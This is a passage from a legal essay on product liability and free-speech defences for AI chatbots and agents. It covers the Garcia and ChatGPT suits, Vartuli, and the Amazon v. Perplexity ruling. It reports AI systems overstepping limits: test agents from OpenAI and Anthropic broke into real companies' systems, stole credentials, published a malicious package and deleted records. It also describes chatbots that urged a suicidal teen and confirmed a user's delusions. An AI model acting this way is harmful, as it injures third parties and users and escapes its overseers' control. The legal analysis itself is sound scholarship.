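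Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys, whom he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys chatbot that he would come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterward.

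Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service. Florida follows Section 402A, which does not define "product". Conway noted that the state's supreme court looks to the purposes of strict liability and to decisions elsewhere before extending it. The supreme court had already extended it to companies that lease out products instead of selling them. That precedent should make it harder for a software company in Florida to avoid strict liability by arguing that it only licenses its program.

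Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She reasoned that although Sewell may have been harmed through conversations, the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

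That last step is too easy, since almost all harmful content depends on some earlier decision about how to produce it. The mushroom encyclopedia could mislead its readers only because Putnam had no system for checking facts, and Sneed did not call that a design defect in the book. If enabling harmful words were enough to make a design defective, a plaintiff could recast any complaint about words as one about design. The age check is a better ground, because turning a 14-year-old away would have prevented these conversations without anyone having to judge what the characters said.

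The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's speech, and Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert that right on its users' behalf. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared their characters to video game characters and people on social media, both of which receive protection, but had not explained how they were alike. She found more help in Justice Barrett's 2024 concurrence in a Supreme Court case on content moderation. Barrett suggested that when engineers write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. If a company instead asks a large language model to decide what is hateful, it is less clear that any person has made such a choice. Conway thought Character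 A.I.'s output was closer to the second situation.

Conway left open whether the outputs are protected speech. Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing Garcia, overstated the ruling when it summarized it as meaning that they are not protected because they lack human intention. Conway also let the claims for negligence and failure to warn proceed, along with the claims against Google, but rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

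In July 2025, the court denied Character Technologies' request for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products or speech, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### Separating a chatbot's words from its design

The line between design and content works fairly well for social media because different people are responsible for each. Engineers at Snap built the Speed Filter and users took the pictures, so a court can find fault with the filter without reading any posts. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed an earlier claim, brought after a girl watched a Netflix series involving suicide and later killed herself, because there would have been no claim without the series. She distinguished the social media suits because they were about how the apps worked.

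The developer's model, not the user, generates the chatbot's half of a conversation. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it tends to produce the kind of text the developer wants, and those same numbers help produce every sentence. A chatbot's affectionate manner consists of the affectionate things it tends to write, and the model has no separate part for affection that an engineer could remove and inspect.

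Some of the features in *Garcia* can be separated from the chatbot's words. An age check, a reporting button and the "typing" ellipsis are part of the ordinary program around the model, and the company could change them without changing what the chatbot says. Human mannerisms are harder to classify because they include words, such as "uhm" or a claim to be a real person, but Conway listed them among the complaints about design.

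She had a reasonable basis for doing so, because a developer can test and change a tendency that appears across thousands of conversations, but can't redesign a single remark after the model has made it. The developer can measure how often its model claims to be human, train it further and measure again, much as a manufacturer might test how often a fastening slips. So a court could treat a recurring tendency as part of the design and an isolated remark as content. Some cases in between would be difficult, but so was the label on an edited photo, which Gonzalez Rogers was able to decide.

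The distinction would not always help the people who most need it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If the fault is the schedule, the claim resembles the one about the mushroom encyclopedia. To rely on *Garcia*, the parents would probably have to blame a more general fault, such as the lack of a safeguard against planning withdrawal from essential drugs. Most people would blame the schedule, but a good lawyer can nearly always find a missing safeguard to complain about instead. This suggests that the outcome could depend more on how the lawyer writes the complaint than on what happened to the patient.

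### The free-speech objection

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who specializes in the internet, rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas. He calls it "illusory", the word Sneed had used about the rule for how-to books, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what the app does. He also argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression. Goldman would prefer a flat rule that intangible things are never products. He finds it absurd to doubt that words strung together are speech, and thinks the only real question is who the speaker is.

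FIRE's page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes how the free-speech advocacy group urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE argued that the First Amendment protects AI output just as it protects expression that people create with any other tool.

The comparison with other tools is weaker for a companion chatbot than for a word processor. A novelist who uses AI to draft a chapter decides what to keep and publishes it as her own. Sewell did not write the character's replies, and nobody at Character Technologies chose them or read them before he did. But Goldman and FIRE's argument does not depend on a human author, because listeners also have rights, as Conway accepted. People can have a legitimate interest in reading text that no person composed.

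Goldman is right that design and expression overlap, but his conclusion does not follow for every feature. An age check has the same function in a chess app as in a romance app. He replies that the absence of age checks cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. That claim was too broad at least by June 2025, a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The decision was about sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for a general chatbot.

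Lawyers who advise on product claims take a more favorable view of the recent rulings. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a Chambers practice guide, interprets *Garcia* and the social media decision as applying one method, asking whether the design behaves like something that product liability already regulates. That describes what the judges did, but it does not answer Goldman's objection when the fault lies in the model's choice of words. Making a developer pay damages because its chatbot is too affectionate would pressure the developer to change how the chatbot writes. Courts have already disagreed about similar claims. Goldman points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court reasoned that "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying "engaging", and that expression does not lose its protection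 by being effective.

Barrett's reasoning creates a dilemma for plaintiffs. If they prove that a developer deliberately trained its chatbot to sound loving, the words look more like the developer's own expression, which strengthens the speech defense. If nobody chose the words, that defense is weaker, but the fault is harder to describe as a design choice. Strict liability reduces the problem because it does not depend on intent. A ruling that the output is speech also would not automatically end a case. Patients and clients can sue doctors and lawyers for careless advice, even though that advice is speech.

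### The ChatGPT cases

The next rulings are likely to involve OpenAI. On February 3, 2026, Judge Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve suits from around California into one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Seven plaintiffs or families had asked for this with OpenAI's support, but the plaintiffs in two of the other cases objected. Murphy put all the cases on hold until a coordination judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the proceeding's title.

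The lawyers who asked for coordination were careful to describe ChatGPT's faults as design faults. They listed human mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, a heightened tendency to agree with users, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and availability at all hours. The tendency to agree is harder to separate from what ChatGPT writes than the memory or the availability. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), so the older argument about services will probably return.

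One of the twelve cases has a counterpart in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate claims the chatbot confirmed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was trying to kill him. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, his mother's estate sued in state court and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the two cases were so similar.

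On April 13, 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, since a model might encourage delusions in a way that leads to suicide but not to violence against others. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other, which matters for the claim that it failed to warn. Seeborg was deciding which court should hear the claims and did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product. But his description of the dispute shows how hard it will be to separate ChatGPT's words from its design, because the alleged fault is that the model encourages delusions, which it can do only through what it writes.

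Section 230 looks like a poor defense in these cases. The law firm Houston Harbaugh points out that the immunity has always depended on the harmful material coming from someone else, whereas ChatGPT arguably writes its own. Developers could answer that a chatbot works more like a search engine and only condenses what other people have written. That argument might succeed where a chatbot repeats a passage from a website, but it is much less convincing for a message that tells Soelberg he is not crazy, because no third party wrote that to him. The commentator in the National Law Review also expects the defense to fail.

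In a comparable dispute over social media, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict is stronger evidence of what plaintiffs can achieve than any ruling on a motion to dismiss, because the jurors had heard evidence from both sides. But it does not establish that the platforms are products, since a company can be negligent in designing something that is not a product. SCOCAblog, which covers California's supreme court, was still arguing after the verdict that the state's courts should treat platform features as products.

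OpenAI is also contesting negligence in a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

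## Whether an agent's action is still information

A chatbot can injure people only through words that somebody reads. An AI agent can also injure them through tool calls, which another program executes, and this gives plaintiffs an argument that the families in the chatbot cases did not have. It has three premises:

1. The information exception protects ideas that reach a person who can judge them.
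2. A machine executes a tool call, and nobody has to read it first.
3. A tool call conveys no idea to an audience.

If all three are true, the exception does not cover tool calls, but that alone would not make an agent a product. A haircut, for example, is neither information nor a product. A plaintiff who gets past the exception still needs a reason to treat the agent as a product, like the lathe in *Greenman*.

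No court has announced a rule that the exception depends on a reader. That is an interpretation of the cases, though it fits the results fairly well. The mushroom hunters could have checked a second book, while the pilots could not see the ground. In *Rodgers*, the risk score went to a judge, who decided whether to release the defendant. But Sneed and the 1998 Restatement state the rule in terms of tangible things, and a court following that wording could dismiss a claim about a tool call without asking whether anyone read it.

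The flight chart cases give plaintiffs a decent answer. Pilots are trained to read charts, yet courts still allowed strict liability when a chart was wrong. If information can be a product when its reader has little chance to check it, it is hard to see why it should stop being one when it has no reader at all. Sneed's main reason for the exception was that authors would keep their ideas to themselves for fear of lawsuits, and that concern also seems not to apply here. The public loses no ideas if developers become more nervous about letting their agents send a command that deletes a database.

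### Trading signals

The closest precedent is the Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), which concerned a computer program called Recurrence. The program told its users when to buy and sell currency futures, which are contracts to trade a currency later at a price fixed now. Vartuli's company, AVCO, charged between $1,500 and $4,500 for it and took in more than $4 million. A customer fed live market prices into a computer, waited for "buy" or "sell" to appear on the screen, and phoned a broker. The advertisements promised that there was nothing to interpret and told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". One advertisement claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but that figure came from simulated trades, and people who traded real money on the signals suffered substantial losses.

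The federal futures regulator sued AVCO and Vartuli for fraud and for failing to register as a trading advisor. Vartuli replied that Recurrence was speech, so the government could not make him register before publishing it. Judge Sack rejected that defense, writing that the signals were supposed to make customers act without thinking or deciding anything for themselves. The usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the pursuit of truth or the working of democracy, did not apply to them. In his view, Recurrence did not differ materially from a system whose signals triggered the trades electronically, and it was irrelevant that a person carried the signal to the broker.

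Sack's hypothetical electronic system closely resembles an agent that makes tool calls. He assumed that signals between machines would not be protected speech, and reasoned from that to the harder case of a human customer. A plaintiff injured by a tool call needs only the assumption about machines, not its extension to human customers.

*Vartuli* is still weaker authority than it appears. Only one other judge joined this part of the opinion, because the third thought the court should have avoided the constitutional question. The case also concerned a license, not compensation for an injury. In addition, state courts can give publishers more protection from tort liability than the Constitution requires. A ruling that tool calls are not protected speech would therefore remove the best reason for extending the information exception to them, but courts could still extend it.

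Sack also warned against stretching his reasoning to deny protection to instructions such as those officers give soldiers or doctors give patients. He accepted that some customers had probably used Recurrence only as a source of advice, and that for them its output may well have been protected speech. He told the trial court to narrow its injunction, which as written would have stopped AVCO from selling the same program as an academic commentary on the markets without registering.

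Under *Vartuli*, the same output can be speech or not depending on how the seller means people to use it, so a developer's advertising becomes evidence. A company that markets an agent as something to leave running overnight will find it harder to argue in court that each command was only a suggestion.

### Code that people read

Developers can point to other cases in which courts treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government could not require Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The panel found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court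 for the District of Columbia ruled for plaintiffs who published books, newsletters, websites and software about futures trading and had challenged the same registration rule that AVCO had ignored.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful because the Second Circuit decided it a year after *Vartuli* and had to reconcile the two ideas. A magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the code was speech, since programmers can learn from reading it, but upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted what the program does when a computer runs it. The court explained that *Vartuli* had not considered code as a message from one programmer to another, and that what code conveys to the computer gets no protection.

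A coding agent produces both kinds of output. If it writes a program that an engineer studies before using, the program has an audience, much as Bernstein's did. No one read the deletion command in example B before it ran. An engineer could read it in a log afterward, but the database was already gone, and the loss did not result from anyone reading the command.

A developer might object that the same model produces both the commands and the text. If strict liability for tool calls led the company to retrain the model to be more cautious, the model might also tell users less, and they would lose information they have a right to read. This could happen, but a developer can usually take cheaper precautions in the ordinary program around the model. That program can refuse to delete a live database, or limit which files the agent can reach, without changing what the model tells users. A publisher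 doesn't have this option, because the only way to make a mushroom guide safer is to change its contents.

### Mass-produced agents and custom ones

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, New York University law professor Sharkey (2024) argues that courts deciding whether AI is a product should drop the tangibility test and ask whether the technology is mass-produced and exposes society to widespread harm. On this account, product liability has always changed with technology. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. Cars, however, could injure drivers and pedestrians who had never dealt with the manufacturer, and after their arrival an early twentieth-century case, *MacPherson v. Buick*, removed the contract requirement for negligence claims. Mass production later led to strict liability, and AI would be the next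 step.

The proposal has some support in existing law. The 1998 Restatement says that when the definition of a product gives no clear answer, courts decide according to the policies behind strict liability. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba classes were not products, partly because the business marketed them to a small group of vacationers rather than the general public. An Ohio court reached the same conclusion about a one-of-a-kind swimming pool, whose builder had no mass market over which to spread the cost of accidents. In *Saloomey*, the court held that Jeppesen's charts were products because Jeppesen had mass-produced them.

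But Putnam's mushroom book was mass-produced too, so the test alone would probably overturn *Winter*. Sharkey, who called the reasoning in that case "hair-splitting", might not mind. The essay mentions an AI system that put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and questions whether the result should depend on the physical form of the information. A court that took this view would not need to distinguish an agent's commands from a chatbot's sentences, since both come from the same mass-produced model. It would still have to address Sneed's concern about free expression, which mass production does not resolve.

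The two arguments are stronger together. Mass production is a reason to treat an agent as a product, and the lack of a reader is a reason not to apply the information exception to the agent's commands. A court could accept both without departing from *Winter*.

Sharkey also suggests the shortcut of asking who could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, the scholar behind this idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", was the judge who joined Sack's opinion in *Vartuli*. Sharkey finds a version of the idea in *Brookes*, where the Florida court thought Lyft was in the best position to control the risks of its app. Although the test seems a good way to decide who should pay, it seems a poor guide to what counts as a product. Surgery is a service even though the surgeon can usually avoid a surgical mistake more cheaply than anyone else.

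Developers that run an agent on their own servers and adapt it to each customer have a stronger argument that they are selling a service. Sharkey concedes that an agent trained further on one law firm's past work to imitate the firm's style may look like a service. ChatGPT looks more like an off-the-shelf product, because its underlying code is the same for everyone. A California trial court, however, held that social media platforms were not products even though all users share a common algorithm, because each user has a different experience and a product is "a static thing". An agent's behavior varies even more, since it depends on the task, the tools and the results of earlier steps.

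Neither point seems decisive. Customizing an agent often means adding instructions and tools to a model that many other businesses also use. If the wrong dose in example A comes from a fault in the shared model, the customization did not cause it. If it comes from instructions that one clinic wrote, the clinic can fairly say that it provides a service, but that does not make the developer's model a service.

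An AI agent fits neither category in another California court's definition of products and services, which Sharkey quotes. The definition describes a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". When an agent reorders a medicine, nobody at the developer performs anything, whether the model runs on the developer's servers or the customer's, so the reorder is not a service. The agent is not a product either, because the definition requires a product to be "a physical article". The judges presumably did not anticipate something that acts but is neither a person nor a physical object.

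### People who approve the action

A deployer can require a person to approve each tool call before it runs. The developer would then argue that someone read the call and could have rejected it.

*Vartuli* only partly answers this. Sack disregarded the human link in the chain because AVCO had told its customers to obey its signals. An approval screen invites the second-guessing that AVCO forbade. If the engineer in example B sees the whole deletion command, knows which database is live, and clicks "yes", the agent's output has worked much like a consultant's bad advice, which the engineer had a fair chance to reject. But if the screen only asks whether to "continue with cleanup", or this is the eightieth request of the afternoon, the engineer is closer to AVCO's customers, who passed signals along without thinking about them.

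If an agent's status depended only on the quality of the approval, it could be a product at one moment and a source of information at the next. In the Utah pilot, physicians check only the first 250 requests in each group of medicines in advance, so the same software would be informing a doctor at request 250 and acting at request 251. The 1998 Restatement also has the judge decide whether something is a product, which is awkward if the answer depends on facts such as how tired an engineer was when approving an action.

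It would be simpler to treat the agent as a product throughout and consider the approval when the court decides what caused the injury and how to divide the blame. Gates took roughly this approach to the pilots' negligence in *Fluor*, which could reduce the damages but did not stop the chart from being a product.

In Example A, someone usually reads the agent's order even without an approval screen, because a pharmacist normally checks a prescription before handing over the medicine. How much this helps the developer depends on the error. A tenfold overdose should stand out, and the developer could reasonably argue that catching it was the pharmacist's job. But suppose the agent orders 20 milligrams for a patient who takes 10, and both are common doses. Without the patient's history, the pharmacist has little more chance of noticing the error than the pilot in *Saloomey* had of knowing that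 Martinsburg lacked a full landing system. The patient could then rely on the chart cases even though the pharmacist read the order.

The result might be different if the agent orders the right tablets but tells the patient to take two instead of one. That claim is about advice to a person, and Sack's examples of orders that may keep their protection included doctors' instructions to patients. The patient could suffer the same overdose either way, but have a much weaker product claim if the error was in the advice. This difference is uncomfortable, but the mushroom and chart cases already produce one like it.

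### Actions that are messages

Some tool calls do convey ideas to an audience, as when an agent sends an email or fills in an online form that a person then reads. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that an AI agent submitted a false report about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The complaint, which names five AI companies as defendants, relies on an ABC News story that traced the report to an Anthropic model. The plaintiffs seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, so the court need not decide what counts as a product.

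If the allegation is true, it is a clear exception to the claim that tool calls have no audience, because the tip went to police officers, who have some practice at doubting tips. A plaintiff could reply that the agent's fault lay in contacting the police at all, whatever it told them. Gonzalez Rogers used a similar idea when she let claims proceed over app features that worked the same way regardless of what people posted. The reply is convincing for some injuries. For example, an agent that sends a hundred thousand emails can bring down a mail server even if every email is true and polite.

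The argument is less convincing if detectives arrest an innocent person because they believed an agent's false tip. The harm then comes from the falsehood, and American law already has a tort for false statements about people, defamation. On matters of public concern, the Supreme Court does not let states impose liability for defamation without some fault. A court should probably not let a plaintiff avoid that limit by calling a false accusation a defective product, even though the agent delivered the accusation through a tool call.

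Written orders fall in between. An agent might email a warehouse to ship 500 crates, and a clerk might do it without questioning the order. That closely resembles Recurrence, but Sack's warning also covered restaurant patrons who give orders to waiters. The answer may depend on the clerk's job. If the company expects the clerk to question odd orders, the email is information that somebody failed to question. If the clerk only types the number into another system, there is little reason to treat the email differently from a tool call that goes straight to the warehouse's software.

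### "A tool, not a person"

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on an AI agent's actions in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can carry out instructions such as buying toilet paper on Amazon. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Ninth Circuit* that Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity kept letting customers use it there and did not have it identify itself to Amazon. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay off the site while the case continued.

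The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the question as new to the courts. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that this word covers only people and organizations. The assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". The court therefore treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon's servers, through the customer's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court on August 18, as FindLaw reported, but the court refused on September 10 to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

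When the 2026 court used the word "tool", it was contrasting tools with people, because the statute says "whoever", and not with services or information. A reference book is a tool in that sense and is still information. Plaintiffs in product cases will want to quote the word anyway, because the lathe in *Greenman* was a tool and Sneed called flight charts technical tools when he explained why they were products.

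McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges limiting their holding to "access" under the hacking statute. They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". The separation makes sense because people can go to prison for violating the hacking statute, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favor, a rule that tort law doesn't have. The appeal also concerned only a temporary order, so the court judged Amazon's chances of winning without deciding the whole case.

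Developers may also try to use the ruling to argue that an agent's acts are the user's. That argument can defeat a hacking claim, but it matters less in product liability, where somebody is nearly always using the product when it causes an injury. Greenman was operating the lathe himself, and Yuba was still held liable. In a comment at the end of McCarthy's post, Goldman notes that the reasoning may not protect every developer even under the hacking statute. Courts will have to examine how much each company does to help its users, and a company that does enough may itself be treated as having accessed the computer.

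The ruling is of little help with example C, in which nobody asked the agent to enter the stranger's server. The Ninth Circuit could name the customer as the person responsible because the customer had sent the assistant shopping. According to Masnick, commentators generally think that the developers whose agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 probably did not violate the hacking statute, because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. If they are right, the victims may have to rely mainly on tort law for compensation.

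### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face was the best-known victim. In July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had taken the answers to a security test from Hugging Face's live database and had used four accounts on four other services without permission, one of them to store data. In August, OpenAI added that the agents had obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, copied some private test data into a public dataset, and taken over part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran their own code, and Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing.

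The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organizations, and Anthropic later published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target in its test. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The later assessment adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
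- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter that company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's online application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

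Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and it first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

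The commands in these break-ins are about as unlike a book as an agent's output can be. Nobody read them before the machines ran them, and the servers' owners were not their audience. The malicious package is slightly different, because anyone browsing the registry could have read its code. *Corley* suggests that this makes little difference, since the harm came from computers that installed the package, not from programmers who learned from it.

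Even so, a product liability claim by Hugging Face would probably fail, because the agents were still inside OpenAI's own tests. Section 402A and *Greenman* cover only products that someone has put on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. If a carmaker's prototype hits a pedestrian during a test drive, the pedestrian can sue the company for careless driving or testing. But nobody has sold the car, so a claim against the company as its seller makes little sense. Selling the same design a year later should not change this, because the car that hit the pedestrian had not reached the market.

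Hugging Face might point out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. If OpenAI was selling that model at the time, it was at least in the business of supplying it. But the copies in the test ran with weaker safeguards than the public versions, and OpenAI had not supplied them to anyone, so a court would probably treat them as equipment that OpenAI was using itself.

The 1998 Restatement is a little wider than Section 402A, since it also covers companies that distribute products commercially without selling them, for example by leasing them or giving away samples. That might matter when a developer lends a model to an outside tester. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. Anthropic had supplied the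 model in the ordinary sense of the word, since someone else was using it. A victim could argue that outside testing is a step toward putting a model on the market. Anthropic could answer that a government safety test is not a commercial transaction, and that its purpose is to find dangers before customers encounter them. Anthropic's argument seems better, although a victim might reasonably ask why a stranger should bear the harm caused by the test.

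Example C therefore depends on whether the agent was already on the market or still being tested. If a business bought the agent and the agent entered a stranger's server while doing the business's work, the stranger can argue that a product on the market acted dangerously, with no reader between its action and the harm. If the developer was still testing the agent, the stranger would ordinarily have to prove negligence. The stolen data may be the same in both cases, and the stranger may be unable to tell from the server's records whether the agent had been sold or was being tested.

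## What makes an agent defective

Suppose a court accepts that an AI agent is a product. The injured person must then show that the agent was defective, as Greenman did when his experts testified about the lathe's set screws. Section 2 of the 1998 Restatement sets out the tests for the three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. The usual example is a soda bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
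- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every copy carries the same danger.
- A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. The words "reasonable" and "foreseeable" in the other two tests come from negligence law, so a developer that took every sensible precaution will usually win under those tests. The patient in example A would therefore want the wrong dose treated as a manufacturing defect, while the developer would want it treated as a question of design.

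### What one wrong order proves

The patient can argue that the developer designed the agent to reorder the prescribed dose, and that it ordered something else. On this argument, the order departed from the intended design, as a cracked bottle does, so the developer should be liable no matter how careful it was.

The developer would answer that nothing went wrong in making this copy. All its customers use the same model, and its outputs are usually partly random. The same kind of request might produce a wrong order 40 times in a million. On this view, those 40 errors are an expected result of the model's design, and the patient has to show that a better design was available.

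An agent's error may still be a defect even if the developer expected some errors. A bottling plant knows roughly how many cracked bottles it ships per million, and it could ship fewer by running the machines more slowly and inspecting more, yet courts treat each crack as a manufacturing defect. But a cracked bottle is a separate object that an expert can measure against the specification, whereas the agent that placed the wrong order is intact. The agent is more like a smoke alarm that misses one fire in 25,000, even though an engineer who opens it afterward finds every part exactly as designed.

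Whether an AI agent's harmful mistake is a manufacturing defect depends largely on what a court means by "intended design". If it means the behavior the developer wanted, every harmful mistake is a manufacturing defect, including mistakes that nobody knows how to prevent. That would be a harsher rule than carmakers face, since a crash doesn't automatically count as a manufacturing defect even though no carmaker intends its cars to crash.

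Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected a similar argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and asked her to delay ruling because experts had not yet agreed on how to classify such mistakes. She called the argument "specious" and wrote that a manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular item, which is different from a fault throughout a product line.

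Bloom's ruling leaves open a case in which the plaintiff produces the developer's own specification and a record of the agent violating it, because the *Benavides* plaintiffs had no evidence that this car's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. Still, her point about product lines counts against treating a model's ordinary mistakes as manufacturing defects. The label fits better when one customer's copy differs from the rest, for example because a server loaded a corrupted file or an outdated version that lacked a dose check.

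### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

A plaintiff can sometimes win without identifying a specific defect. Under the malfunction doctrine in section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something else.

Florida has its own version, the *Cassisi* inference, named after a 1981 case against the appliance maker Maytag. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) describes a recent use of it. Robert Hetsler was in his Ford Mustang in 2017 when it exploded. He was burned over much of his body and lost both hands. Experts never found the cause, although one theory was that leaking brake fluid had caught fire. Hetsler first said that he had been asleep with the engine idling, and later that he had been driving. A jury awarded him $103 million, and a Florida appeals court upheld the award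 in July 2026. Another company had supercharged the car before a Ford dealership sold it, so the decision may encourage plaintiffs in cases where the agent came through a deployer. But the judges mostly faulted the quality of Ford's arguments, so the decision does not show how broadly the doctrine applies.

The doctrine suits some agent failures better than others. Courts use it mainly for manufacturing defects, but the Restatement's commentary extends it to designs that fail in an equally obvious way, such as a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. A coding agent that deletes the live database during routine work, as in example B, has failed about as obviously. The doctrine is harder to apply when an agent orders a dose of 20 milligrams instead of 10, because the order looks the same whether the error came from a bad design or from the small error rate that remains in a good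 one.

The plaintiff must also address other possible causes, such as a vague instruction or a wrong entry in the pharmacy's database. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that courts often can't separate the machine's contribution from the person's, because an agent's behavior is partly random and changes with each exchange with the user. They want the law to stop trying to trace the cause and to use strict or no-fault compensation schemes instead. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the general rules of the common law are ready for AI as they stand. The malfunction doctrine supports Dickinson up to a point, because courts were compensating people for unexplained failures long before AI agents existed. An agent's run can also leave a step-by-step record, which an exploding car does not, so it seems too early to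 give up on tracing causes.

### Two tests for a bad design

If the patient can't prove a manufacturing defect, the case will probably depend on whether the design was defective. American courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one whose added safety is worth its cost.

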